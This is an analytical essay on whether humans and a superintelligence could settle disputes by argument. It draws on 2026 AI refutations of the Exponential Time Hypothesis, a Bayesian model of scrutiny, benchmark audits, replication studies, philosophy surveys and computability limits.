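# Whether humans and a superintelligence can settle by argument which of them is right

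## What it would take for an argument to settle the dispute

A superintelligence is a reasoner that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Suppose one tells us that a position human experts have examined for decades is wrong, and gives its reasons. For the argument to settle the dispute, both sides would have to end up agreeing on the right answer because of those reasons.

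Something close to this happened on October 26, 2026, when two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. The problem is to decide whether a formula that joins many short clauses, each with at most three terms, can be made true by some choice of "true" or "false" for every variable. Trying every choice for n variables takes about 2^n steps. Better algorithms exist, but the hypothesis holds that the time must still grow exponentially, with every algorithm needing at least about 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas, for some fixed number c above zero. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999, and hundreds of papers take it as their starting point, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The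 computer scientist Daniel Lokshtanov said the news might make about 50 of his own papers irrelevant or force him to re-examine them, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

Nobody can test Anthropic's claim by running the algorithm. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that the algorithm beats brute force only on formulas with more than 10^10000 variables, and the observable universe holds something like 10^80 atoms. So the claim can be judged only by its proofs. Nobody has shown that the AI models behind the proofs are superintelligent in the full sense, but the experts now reading them are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a superintelligence.

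### Two starting views

Many people first assume that the superintelligence would know who is right. Finding the flaw in an argument is an intellectual task, and a superintelligence is by definition better than us at those. It will have read the human defence of the position, including all the standard replies to objections, and will probably have considered most of what we might add, yet it still disagrees. On this view, we should recheck our reasoning, as a schoolchild should redo a sum that differs from an accountant's.

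The opposite view starts from scrutiny, meaning repeated attempts by competent people to find a flaw in a position. Over decades the examiners differ in training and temperament, and some of them would make their names by overturning the accepted answer. Each failed attempt is some evidence that there is no flaw to find. The superintelligence's argument, by contrast, is new, and perhaps nobody except its author has tried to break it. Very able reasoners also make very able mistakes, which are the hardest kind to catch. (Scrutiny seldom ends in unanimity, it should be said. Ryan Williams of MIT had doubted ETH for years and felt vindicated in October, while Paturi was surprised, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*.)

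Both views can be true as generalisations. Suppose that a superintelligence is right about 99% of yes-or-no questions, that 99% of long-examined positions are right, and that the errors on the two sides are independent. When the two conflict, one of them must be wrong, and each is equally likely to be the one. If the superintelligence is instead right 99.9% of the time, the odds are about ten to one in its favour. The odds therefore depend on small differences between two error rates that nobody has measured, which is a good reason to examine the argument as well as the parties.

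The first view also assumes that "far better reasoner" names one coherent thing, which the psychologist Steven Pinker doubts. In an essay for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Pinker argued that intelligence is the use of information to attain a goal in an environment, so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, answered that a simulation of Albert Einstein that thinks a thousand times faster than the original, for example, would count as superintelligence. Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", referring to quantum physics and to Einstein's view that only a world government could save mankind. In a second round, which Aaronson posted a month later as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone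 could recognise but which correspond to no real phenomenon. Aaronson answered that if we could recognise superintelligence, then the concept is coherent, and the only remaining question is whether anyone can build it.

Aaronson is more convincing than Pinker on coherence. Pinker's remark about Einstein is a stronger objection, because it suggests that a mind can be superior in some fields and not in others. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. The definition above requires superiority in *nearly* every intellectual task, and success in mathematics cannot show whether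 moral judgement is one of the exceptions.

### What counts as settling

A correctness dispute is a disagreement about whether a claim is true or an argument is sound. In a clash of interests, the two sides may agree on every fact and still quarrel, as when a landlord and a tenant want different rents, and no proof will settle it. If they disagree about whether the boiler is safe, one of them is wrong, and in principle somebody could show it.

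Settling such a dispute by argument means that both sides come to agree because the argument shows the answer, and the answer is right. The definition is demanding, and several familiar ways of ending a dispute fall short of it:

- **Persuasion** may bring agreement through charm, repetition or fatigue. All of these work about as well for a false claim as for a true one.
- A **vote** produces a decision. The losing side can go home believing exactly what it believed before.
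- **Deference** is believing something because a better-placed reasoner believes it, without seeing why it is true.

People constantly defer to others, and doing so is often sensible. *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?*, a contribution to an online discussion of disagreements in which neither side can prove its case, says that bystanders typically estimate how reliable each party's intuitions are, partly from how accurate each person has been before, and combine the two positions accordingly. But this procedure judges the speakers rather than their arguments, so a bystander could follow it without understanding either argument.

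An argument settles the dispute only if the answer it reaches is right. Correctness is harder to observe than agreement, so two parties who agree cannot tell from that alone whether they have settled the dispute or only stopped arguing.

### Three disputes

What it takes to settle a dispute depends heavily on its subject. Three examples cover most of the range.

*The proof.* A superintelligence says that ETH is false and supplies a proof. This is the October case with a stronger author.

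In a hypothetical case, doctors have prescribed a drug for forty years, and several trials support the belief that it prolongs life. The superintelligence says the drug does not prolong life, and offers as reasons a new analysis of old patient records and a long account of how the drug acts in the body.

A parent's own child and two children of strangers are drowning, and the parent can reach either their own child or the other two. Most people think the parent may save their own child, and moral philosophers have examined the question closely for generations. The superintelligence says the parent must save the other two.

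The proof and the medicine raise checkable questions, meaning that proof, calculation, experiment or later events can confirm the answer, whoever proposed it. The parent's case does not obviously raise one. "Ilio", a commenter on Aaronson's second post, worried that a thousand copies of the best philosophers might only produce more philosophy books on the same old themes. If so, a superintelligence could surpass every living ethicist and still offer nothing that ends the dispute.

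### Three questions

For an argument to settle any of these, the answer to each of the following has to be yes:

1. Can the superintelligence tell who is right?
2. Can it show us, that is, can it set out the reasons in steps within human reach?
3. Can we tell that it has shown us, as opposed to having given us something that merely looks like a demonstration?

These are separate questions, because each can fail while the other two hold.

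If the existing records on the medicine are so thin that they fit both a drug that adds a year of life and one that adds nothing, no amount of thought will show which it is. In his exchange with Aaronson, Pinker made this point about science in general, saying that somebody still has to run the clinical trials and that the data arrive only as fast as the world produces them. Aaronson conceded something similar about his accelerated Einstein, who could propose experiments to human physicists but would then wait, by his own clock, an excruciatingly long time for the results. Here the superintelligence cannot yet tell who is right, but only because it lacks data. With a large enough trial, it could lay out the numbers, and any competent statistician could read them.

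The parent's case can fail at the second question. Suppose there is a right answer and the superintelligence has found it by weighing a hundred thousand cases together, where no single case decides the matter and no shorter argument would establish the result. It can give us a summary, but a good philosopher, who knows what a demonstration looks like, will correctly object that the summary doesn't support the conclusion. James Cross, another commenter under Aaronson's second post, imagined a more extreme version, in which we understand the machine's thinking the way apes understand human speech, catching some of it and missing most.

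A superintelligence may also be unable to show that it is right because its owner withholds the proof. In October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework beneath much of particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the company then withheld the 1,147-page proof from everyone outside a committee of five physicists while the committee decided what to do with it.

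ETH illustrates the third question. If the published refutations are correct and complete, the models found the answer, and anyone can read the reasons. Yet by November 28, a month after the announcement, no human had confirmed them, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Both companies also supplied versions in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. This helps a good deal, but somebody must still check that the formal proof and the printed one establish the same thing. At Anthropic, AI models made that comparison, and other instances of the models that wrote the Lean proof reviewed it. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one it announced, although Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* adds that the weaker bound would still refute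 ETH.

A formal proof may not match the printed one. When OpenAI released a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic disclosed a similar limit when it published a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Anthropic says in the documentation that no human mathematician has checked the proof, and that Lean verifies the statements in the formal files but does not guarantee that they match everything the paper claims, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams are organising the outside review of OpenAI's ETH proof, and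 they have warned that nobody should take their involvement as certification, Enter.co reports.

When a superintelligence makes a confident claim and its argument leaves us unconvinced, we can't tell from that alone what went wrong. The superintelligence may have been guessing, it may know the answer but have no way to convey it, or it may have given us a valid proof that we are too slow to understand.

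### The novice at the chessboard

Even if the superintelligence set out every step of its argument and hid nothing, humans might still be unable to tell whether it was right. A beginner watching two chess grandmasters knows the rules, sees every move and can confirm that each one is legal. But when White retreats a knight halfway through the game, the beginner can't tell whether this is a blunder or the winning move.

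A beginner trying to judge which of two strong chess players stands better cannot see all he needs on the board, because the point of a good move lies mostly in lines that never get played, such as the attack it prevents or the capture that would now lose a rook. To see why a player retreated a knight, the beginner has to think of the replies that the retreat rules out, which is exactly the skill he is weak in. Asking the players to explain themselves helps less than one would hope, since each can give a fluent account of why he stands better. Arguments work in much the same way. An argument is only as strong as its answers to the best objections, and a weak reasoner will not think of those objections. He can read a sound argument and a subtly broken one in full and find both convincing. Debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers before a human judge, puts the judge in the beginner's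 position.

The beginner can still check that the moves are legal, and he can recognise checkmate when it comes. How much similar checks help depends on the dispute. In a fully formal proof, checking the steps is enough, because if every step obeys the rules, the conclusion follows from the assumptions, even if the checker doesn't understand the strategy. Independent mathematicians could therefore confirm the steps of Alpöge's Riemann proof by running several checking programs over its 17 million lines, as Understanding AI reports, before anyone had worked out how the proof worked. Checking the reasoning about the medicine helps little, because plausible reasoning about drugs is often wrong, but a long enough trial will show whether patients live longer. Neither check is available in the parent's case, because philosophers disagree about which steps in the argument are allowed, and no outcome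 would show who is right.

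## How far scrutiny makes a position likely to be right

A judge who can't follow a superintelligence's argument can still look at the history of the position under attack. If people have searched for a flaw for decades and found none, how much that supports the position depends on how they searched, and above all on whether any of them could have noticed a flaw if there were one.

### Mill, Peirce and Popper

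The classic defence of scrutiny is in *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. He thought human judgement deserves trust only because people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience, so we may rely on a belief only while everyone is free to attack it. Our best-supported beliefs rest on "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". If nobody succeeds, we are "far enough from certainty still", but we have done all that human reason allows. Many long-lived positions fail Mill's condition, since a doctrine that lasted three centuries because its critics lost their jobs has not been tested. His own example of a well-tested belief was Newton's physics, which Einstein replaced within sixty years.

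In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". His example was the speed of light, which investigators estimate from transits of Venus, eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and laboratory or electrical measurements. Their results differ at first but converge as each investigator improves his method. Peirce did not say how long agreement would take, and he allowed that human perversity might keep an arbitrary proposition universally accepted for as long as the human race lasts. A later race of inquirers might then have to find the true opinion. Someone who accepts this account can still think a position is false after fifty years of agreement, and might reasonably regard a superintelligence as filling the role of that later race while humans still exist.

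Karl Popper, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, also held that science advances by trying to refute its theories, but he denied that surviving these attempts makes a theory probable. He thought we should ask which tests a theory has withstood and call it "corroborated" to that extent. One reason, given in a passage from Popper in *Popper's Deductivism*, is that any attempt to justify induction from experience has to rely on induction, which starts an infinite regress. He thought the same problem defeats the weaker claim that induction makes its conclusions probable.

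Popper had another reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he valued theories that claim a great deal, because these are the easiest to test. But the more a theory claims, the more ways it can be wrong and the less probable it is. A scientist who wanted only high probability would do best to claim almost nothing. Popper even argued that a universal law has zero probability on any evidence we could have. *Popper's measure of corroboration and P(h|b)* (2013) shows that, if he is right, his own numerical measure of corroboration cannot be applied.

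Popper held that a universal theory has zero probability, however many tests it passes. That is hard to accept for most of the disputes that matter here. The claim that a particular proof contains no error concerns a finite number of lines, and the claim that a drug prolongs life concerns a finite number of patients, so people can sensibly offer odds on either. Popper's emphasis on severe tests is more useful. Passing a test counts in a theory's favor only if a false theory would probably have failed it, and any estimate of what scrutiny proves should take this into account.

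### A formula for failed searches

Let f be the chance that a position has a flaw before anyone examines it. Suppose n people examine it independently, and each has a chance d of finding an ordinary flaw if there is one. Suppose also that a share u of all flaws lies in a shared blind spot, meaning a kind of flaw that every human examiner misses for the same reason. After n failed searches, the odds that the position is flawed are:

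f/(1 − f) × [u + (1 − u)(1 − d)^n]

The term f/(1 − f) is the odds of a flaw before anyone looked. The bracket is the chance that all n searches fail if a flaw exists. With probability u the flaw lies in the blind spot, where every search fails. With probability 1 − u it lies elsewhere, and n independent examiners all miss it with probability (1 − d)^n. If there is no flaw, every search fails, provided nobody reports a flaw that isn't there. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a flaw after n failed searches are therefore the starting odds multiplied by the bracket.

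Each cell below gives the chance that a flaw remains, assuming that the position had a 50% chance of being flawed at the start (f = 0.5) and that each examiner has a 10% chance of catching an ordinary flaw (d = 0.1). The figures are illustrative, not measured.

| Failed searches (n) | No blind spot (u = 0) | u = 0.05 | u = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 26% | 28% | 32% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5.2% | 17.0% |
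| 100 | 0.003% | 4.8% | 16.7% |

Suppose a position is as likely as not to contain a flaw, and each examiner misses nine flaws in ten. If the examiners share no blind spot and fifty of them find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about one in two hundred, and fifty more make it negligible. If one flaw in twenty lies in a shared blind spot, the chance after fifty examiners is 5.2%, and no number of further examiners could bring it below 4.76%. The 99% reliability that the previous section supposed for long-examined positions would therefore require that no more than about 1% of flaws lie in the shared blind spot.

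The severity of the scrutiny is measured by d, each examiner's chance of finding a flaw if there is one. If the starting chance of a flaw is f = 0.5 and the flaw is so subtle that d is only 1%, fifty failed searches still leave a 38% chance of a flaw, even if the examiners have no blind spot. For Popper's universal laws, f = 1, so the starting odds of a flaw are infinite and no amount of scrutiny can reduce them.

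A journal could estimate d by planting errors in a paper and counting how many its referees find. Estimating u is much harder, because nobody can plant an error they can't think of. The average success rate of examiners doesn't help either. Suppose examiners catch half the kinds of flaw 20% of the time and never catch the other half. They still find 10% of flaws on average, as in the table, but fifty failed searches now leave a 33% chance that the position is flawed.

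### Why fifty examiners may count as five

The formula assumes that the searches are independent, but in practice they rarely are. Suppose that fifty examiners come from five schools, and that the ten members of each school have learned to notice exactly the same things. The position has then survived only five independent searches, which leaves a 37% chance of a flaw, compared with 0.5% after fifty. Trust also reduces the number of independent searches. A mathematician who hears that forty colleagues accept a lemma usually won't check it. That may be sensible for each mathematician, but if only ten of the fifty did their own checking, the table's row for ten searches applies.

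Mill wrote that people who distrust their own judgement rely on the judgement of "the world", by which they mean their own party, sect, church or class. The causes that made a man a Churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist in Peking, so the agreement of his fellow Churchmen adds little support to his opinion. Agreement among the investigators in Peirce's example is much stronger evidence. A mistake in timing the eclipses of Jupiter's moons would not recur in a laboratory measurement, so a shared mistake is unlikely to explain why the results agree.

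Some people who work on a position are trying to prove it rather than looking for a flaw. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a flat plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he believed that a certain arrangement was essentially the best possible. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI model had disproved this. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* reports that some people have suggested Erdős's authority had pointed human mathematicians the wrong way. If most of them were trying to prove him right, eighty years of attention included far fewer searches for a counterexample than it seems. The article adds that a mathematician then got a publicly available model to reproduce the result, which is consistent with people having looked in the wrong direction.

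A second old conjecture was disproved in July. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns when a map built from polynomials has an inverse also built from polynomials. Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions, which he said he had discovered using Claude Fable 5. These cases do not show how often long-standing mathematical beliefs are false. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) repeats a warning from the mathematician Terence Tao that people announce successes and keep quiet about failures, so nobody knows how many problems the AI models tried without success. When Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models a fixed list of 68 open problems and a budget of $300 for each, the best model resolved 3% and the other four resolved none.

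### Two corrected benchmarks

Benchmarks, the standard sets of problems developers use to test AI models, offer cleaner evidence about scrutiny because people check a fixed list of items that others can later recheck.

FrontierMath is a collection of hundreds of very hard mathematics problems, built by the research organisation Epoch AI with more than 60 mathematicians. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). Second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about one problem in twenty. In May 2026, Epoch reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. Human reviewers then went through the set, and Epoch released a corrected version on June 12 (Epoch AI,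 *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). Epoch had found errors in 42% of the problems, and it corrected 135 and removed 12.

AI helped find the errors, but the first round of flags missed some, since the final share was higher than the share first flagged. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called the errors small but critical. The ranking of the models stayed much the same and every model's score rose, as one would expect if some of them had been losing marks for right answers.

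These figures allow an estimate of d. If 42% of the problems were faulty when the second reviewers found faults in 5%, each reviewer had about a 12% chance of noticing a given fault. The estimate is crude because the collection had changed since 2024 and the two checks may have used different standards. Still, it is close to the 10% in the worked example, and it can explain the missed faults without a blind spot. If one or two readers look at each problem and each misses about seven faults in eight, most of the faults will survive. FrontierMath had passed expert review, but review of this kind involves far less scrutiny than a position receives over decades.

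SWE-bench Verified looks more like a case of a shared blind spot. Each problem in this benchmark describes a bug in real software, and hidden tests check whether a model's repair works. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's later audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and OpenAI sent every fault they reported to another team. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. The share is probably lower across the whole benchmark, because faulty problems should be especially common among those that models often fail. If the other 362 were all sound, the overall share would be about 16%.

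In one faulty problem, the tests call a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions. A programmer who fixes the bug correctly but gives the function another name, or doesn't need one, fails the tests. In another problem, the tests check for three bugs, though the description mentions only one. A reviewer who reads the tests alongside the original fix may easily forget that the programmer will see neither. If that is what happened, all three reviewers missed the faults for the same reason, and thirty reviewers working the same way would have done little better.

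The engineers in the audit found these faults once a capable model's repeated failures gave them a reason to look again. This is encouraging because it means some blind spots are only habits of attention. OpenAI recommended replacing the faulty benchmark with SWE-Bench Pro, which it later audited in a similar way. It is harder to say how far an AI's dissent should change our minds when nobody can check the matter afterwards, a question for a later section.

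Adding AI examiners helps only to the extent that they miss different things. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* describes a test in which 64 mathematicians included 99 problems with deliberate contradictions or missing assumptions. On these problems, a model got credit only for pointing out the defect. The best model did so just under half the time, and one family of models did so less than 3% of the time. Longer reasoning made the models better at solving the sound problems but not at spotting the defective ones. Newer models may well do better, but a thousand copies of one model with this weakness would tend to miss the same defects.

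### Replications and reversals

The usual form of scrutiny in the experimental sciences is peer review, in which two or three experts read a paper before a journal accepts it. They judge the design and the analysis but almost never repeat the experiment. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published the results of repeating 100 experiments from leading journals. Statistically significant effects were reported in 97% of the original studies but found in only 36% of the repetitions, and the effects in the repetitions were on average about half as large. In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* with much larger samples, and 13 of them replicated.

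A failed repetition does not prove the original wrong, since chance or a difference in the participants can hide a real effect. But too many repetitions failed for that to explain them all, which suggests that passing peer review is weak evidence that a result is right. Camerer's team also let other researchers bet on which results would hold up. Together, the bettors predicted a success rate of about 63%, very close to the actual 62%, and they were good at picking out the doubtful studies. This is evidence against a shared blind spot, because scientists in the field could tell which results looked fragile when they were asked and paid for being right. Peer review had not made use of their doubts.

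Medicine provides evidence about positions that people acted on for years. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) reviewed ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 articles that tested an established medical practice. The evidence went against the practice in 146 of them (40%) and supported it in 138. Researchers tend to test practices they already doubt, so 40% is surely too high an estimate for medicine as a whole. Even so, the reversals count against the idea that long use makes a belief likely to be right.

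In the 1980s doctors commonly gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to patients who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Irregular heartbeats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them, so the reasoning seemed good. Then, in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients given one of the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 given a placebo. Thousands of doctors had used these drugs, so n in the formula was very large, but d was close to zero because an individual doctor could hardly have noticed the harm. Patients with bad hearts often die anyway, and nobody sees what would have happened without the drug.

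In the previous section's dispute about the medicine, the forty years of prescribing therefore deserve almost no weight, but the several trials that support the drug deserve a good deal, because a useless drug would probably have failed at least one of them. A superintelligence that wants to overturn the belief that the drug works has to explain why those trials supported it.

### Where philosophers end up

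If scrutiny leads examiners to the truth, they should agree more as it continues. In 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers through the PhilPapers website, and 1,785 responded. When asked which general theories of ethics they accepted or leaned towards, 32% chose deontology, which judges acts mainly by duties and rules, 31% chose consequentialism, which judges them by their results, and 37% chose virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Respondents could choose more than one. If exactly one of these theories is right, at least 63% of respondents neither accepted nor leaned towards it, even though Aristotle defended a form of virtue ethics more than two thousand years ago.

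Philosophers agree somewhat more on particular cases. If a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, 63% would divert it onto a track where it kills one, and 13% would not. If the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path, 22% would push him and 56% would not. About 80% also accept that there is a world outside our minds that we can know about. But Chalmers has argued that philosophers have not converged much on the truth about the big questions.

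Specialists are not always the most independent judges of their subject. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, about 15% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards theism, but about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion did. The specialists' better knowledge of the arguments could explain the difference, but many of them presumably chose the subject because they already believed in God, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

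The formula fits philosophy badly because it treats the history of a position as a series of failed searches for flaws. In philosophy, people report flaws in every position all the time, and others deny that they are flaws. When a philosophical position survives, this often means only that its defenders have an answer to each known objection, and those answers may satisfy nobody else.

Most people side with the parent who saves their own child. William Godwin argued for the opposite view in 1793, saying that one should rescue an archbishop from a fire before his chambermaid, even if she were one's own mother, because the archbishop would do more good for the world. Philosophers have known this argument for more than two centuries, so if the common verdict is wrong, it is not because they overlooked the alternative. Most of them reject Godwin's argument because its conclusion seems monstrous.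 Evolution and upbringing have presumably made nearly all of us partial to our own children, and counting the philosophers who agree cannot establish whether that partiality is a sound guide to what parents owe their children or a distortion of our judgement about the lake. Their agreement is about as strong as evidence as it appears if the partiality is a sound guide, but very weak if it is a distortion, because it would then distort nearly everyone's judgement in the same direction.

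### Discarded theories

Scrutiny seems safer to trust in the natural sciences, where theories can be severely tested, but scientists have still abandoned theories that able people had examined for generations. Scientific realists hold that mature and successful theories are at least approximately true, and their best-known argument is that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Larry Laudan attacked this view in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) with a list of abandoned theories that had been successful in their day, including the humours of ancient medicine, phlogiston (a substance that burning bodies supposedly release), caloric (a fluid that supposedly made things hot) and the ether (the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled). Laudan's readers have often concluded by induction that our own best theories will probably be abandoned too.

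Realists answer that many of these theories never passed a demanding test. This is a good reply about the four humours, which nobody used to predict anything precise and surprising, but a poor one about the ether. In 1818 Augustin-Jean Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light to a prize committee in Paris, and one of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, worked out that it implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a round disc. Poisson thought this absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. Few tests could be more severe, yet physicists later gave up the ether on which Fresnel had relied.

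John Worrall argued in a 1989 paper that Fresnel's equations survived in James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory, while physicists discarded Fresnel's picture of what carries the light waves. Popper had observed that a superseded theory often remains valid as a limiting case of its successor, as Newton's physics does. This seems right as a description of what lasts. It is less useful to someone who has to decide in advance, because Fresnel's contemporaries regarded the ether as an essential part of the theory and did not know which parts would survive.

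Another reply, made by Peter Lewis in 2001, is that a list of successful but false theories does not show what share of successful theories are false, just as a long list of wrongful convictions does not show how often courts convict the innocent. Ludwig Fahrbach added that most scientific work is quite recent, while most of Laudan's examples come from the small early part, and that the best theories of the past several decades have been very stable. Lewis is clearly right about the arithmetic, but Fahrbach's point is weaker than it looks because recent theories have also had less time to fail.

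P. Kyle Stanford's version of the historical worry is closer to the shared blind spot. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argued that scientists usually choose a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if they have thought of the true theory, and that they repeatedly had not. Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each proposed a theory of heredity without conceiving of alternatives that fitted the evidence of the time equally well and that later biologists took seriously. If nobody in a period has conceived of an alternative, every examiner misses it, however many there are, so this kind of error belongs in u.

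Realists reply that science now employs many more people, from more varied backgrounds, so it should explore more of the possibilities. Stanford answers that modern funding and peer review reward safe extensions of accepted theories, so more scientists need not produce more varied ideas. Both effects are real, and nobody has measured which is larger.

How much Stanford's argument matters depends on the position. Finding a mistake in a finished proof doesn't require a new theory, because the only alternative to every step being valid is that some step is not. The argument applies more strongly to the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Everyone who worked on the hypothesis could state the alternative, that a much faster algorithm exists, but a main reason for believing the hypothesis was that nobody had thought of such an algorithm in 27 years. If the refutations published in October hold up, that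 long failure by able people was misleading evidence about the hypothesis. It was still a good guide for every formula anyone will ever need to solve, because Anthropic's algorithm helps only with formulas far too large to write down.

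## Whether a superintelligence could tell which arguments are correct

Two AI models have apparently found an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which nobody had managed in 27 years. A sufficiently intelligent reasoner could work out the answer to some of the questions people argue about, but where the obstacle is missing data, a shortage of computing time or a disputed premise, even far greater intelligence might not overcome it. These obstacles limit what a superintelligence could work out, regardless of whether it could convince us.

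### What greater intelligence adds

Many errors come from failing to think of something. An argument by elimination goes wrong if the true explanation was never on the list, and a general claim can survive for decades because nobody tried the one case where it fails. A reasoner that considers far more possibilities will make fewer of these mistakes. In the formula for failed searches, it has a higher d, and it also avoids the part of the shared blind spot u made up of ideas no human happened to have. But if a superintelligence searches for a counterexample and finds none, it still has no proof, only better evidence than the human examiners who found none before it.

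Slips are a different kind of error, and a longer argument is more likely to contain one. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, an argument of 100 steps is entirely correct 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 steps almost never. With one error per 100,000 steps, the longer argument is correct 99% of the time. Human mathematicians keep their arguments short by citing results that other people have proved. The AI-generated proof about Erdős's unit distances took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mainly because it had to derive from first principles a deep result that the paper could cite. A reasoner that can work through every step itself does not need to trust other people's results. But even an argument without slips can reach a false conclusion if it starts from a false premise.

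Biases common to most people are one source of shared blind spots. In a survey from the early 1990s, people offered on average $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog blames this kind of mistake on our inability to picture large numbers, and expects a superintelligence to be free of the standard biases. That seems likely for the biases psychologists have described, since developers can test for those. It is less likely for biases that nobody has noticed, because developers train AI systems on human writing and ratings. A Forethought podcast raises a related worry about moral reasoning, that people might select against conclusions that look weird to them and so lock in something mediocre.

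Some errors persist because the evidence against them is scattered. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed a connection between two groups of medical papers that hardly ever cited each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and the other that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation in the fingers, have unusually viscous blood. Swanson suggested treating the syndrome with fish oil, and a later trial gave his idea some support. A reasoner that had read everything and could consider it all together would presumably find many such connections.

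### Questions that no single method can settle

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no computer program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose somebody had such a program, H. They could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program p and uses H to check whether p stops when it runs on its own text. If H outputs "stops", D runs for ever, and if H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs about it, so H is wrong about D and cannot exist.

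A superintelligence that runs on a computer is itself a program, so Turing's proof applies to it. Kurt Gödel had proved a related result five years earlier, which J. Barkley Rosser later strengthened. In the stronger form, any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, leaves some statements of arithmetic neither provable nor disprovable. The usual axioms of set theory also leave open the continuum hypothesis, which says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of all points on a line. Gödel showed that these axioms, if consistent, cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed that they cannot prove it. A superintelligence could propose a further axiom that settles the hypothesis, but it would then have to defend that axiom.

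People often overstate what these theorems prove. Turing's theorem rules out a single method that can tell, for every program, whether it will stop, but it does not rule out answering that question for a particular program. Anyone can see that a program that prints "hello" and ends will stop. In 2016, Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson had to build a machine with nearly 8,000 internal states to get a specific example for which set theory cannot settle the question.

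Ordinary disputes almost never run into this limit, because they concern finite things. A computer can check a formal proof line by line for false steps, and researchers can count how long patients on a drug lived. The Exponential Time Hypothesis covers infinitely many formulas, so in principle the usual axioms might not settle it, but a sound refutation would show that they do.

### Questions that cost too much to answer

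A question can have a method that would answer it correctly but take too long to carry out. For example, there are about 10^90 ways to assign "true" or "false" to 300 variables, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A computer a million times faster than another can try every assignment for only about twenty more variables in the same time.

Chess programs have beaten every human player for years, but even with their help, nobody knows whether White can force a win from the opening position. In 1989, Jonathan Schaeffer's team began working on the same kind of question for checkers, a much smaller game, and in 2007 they announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. So a reasoner can be far better than us in a field and still not know the answer to one of its simplest questions.

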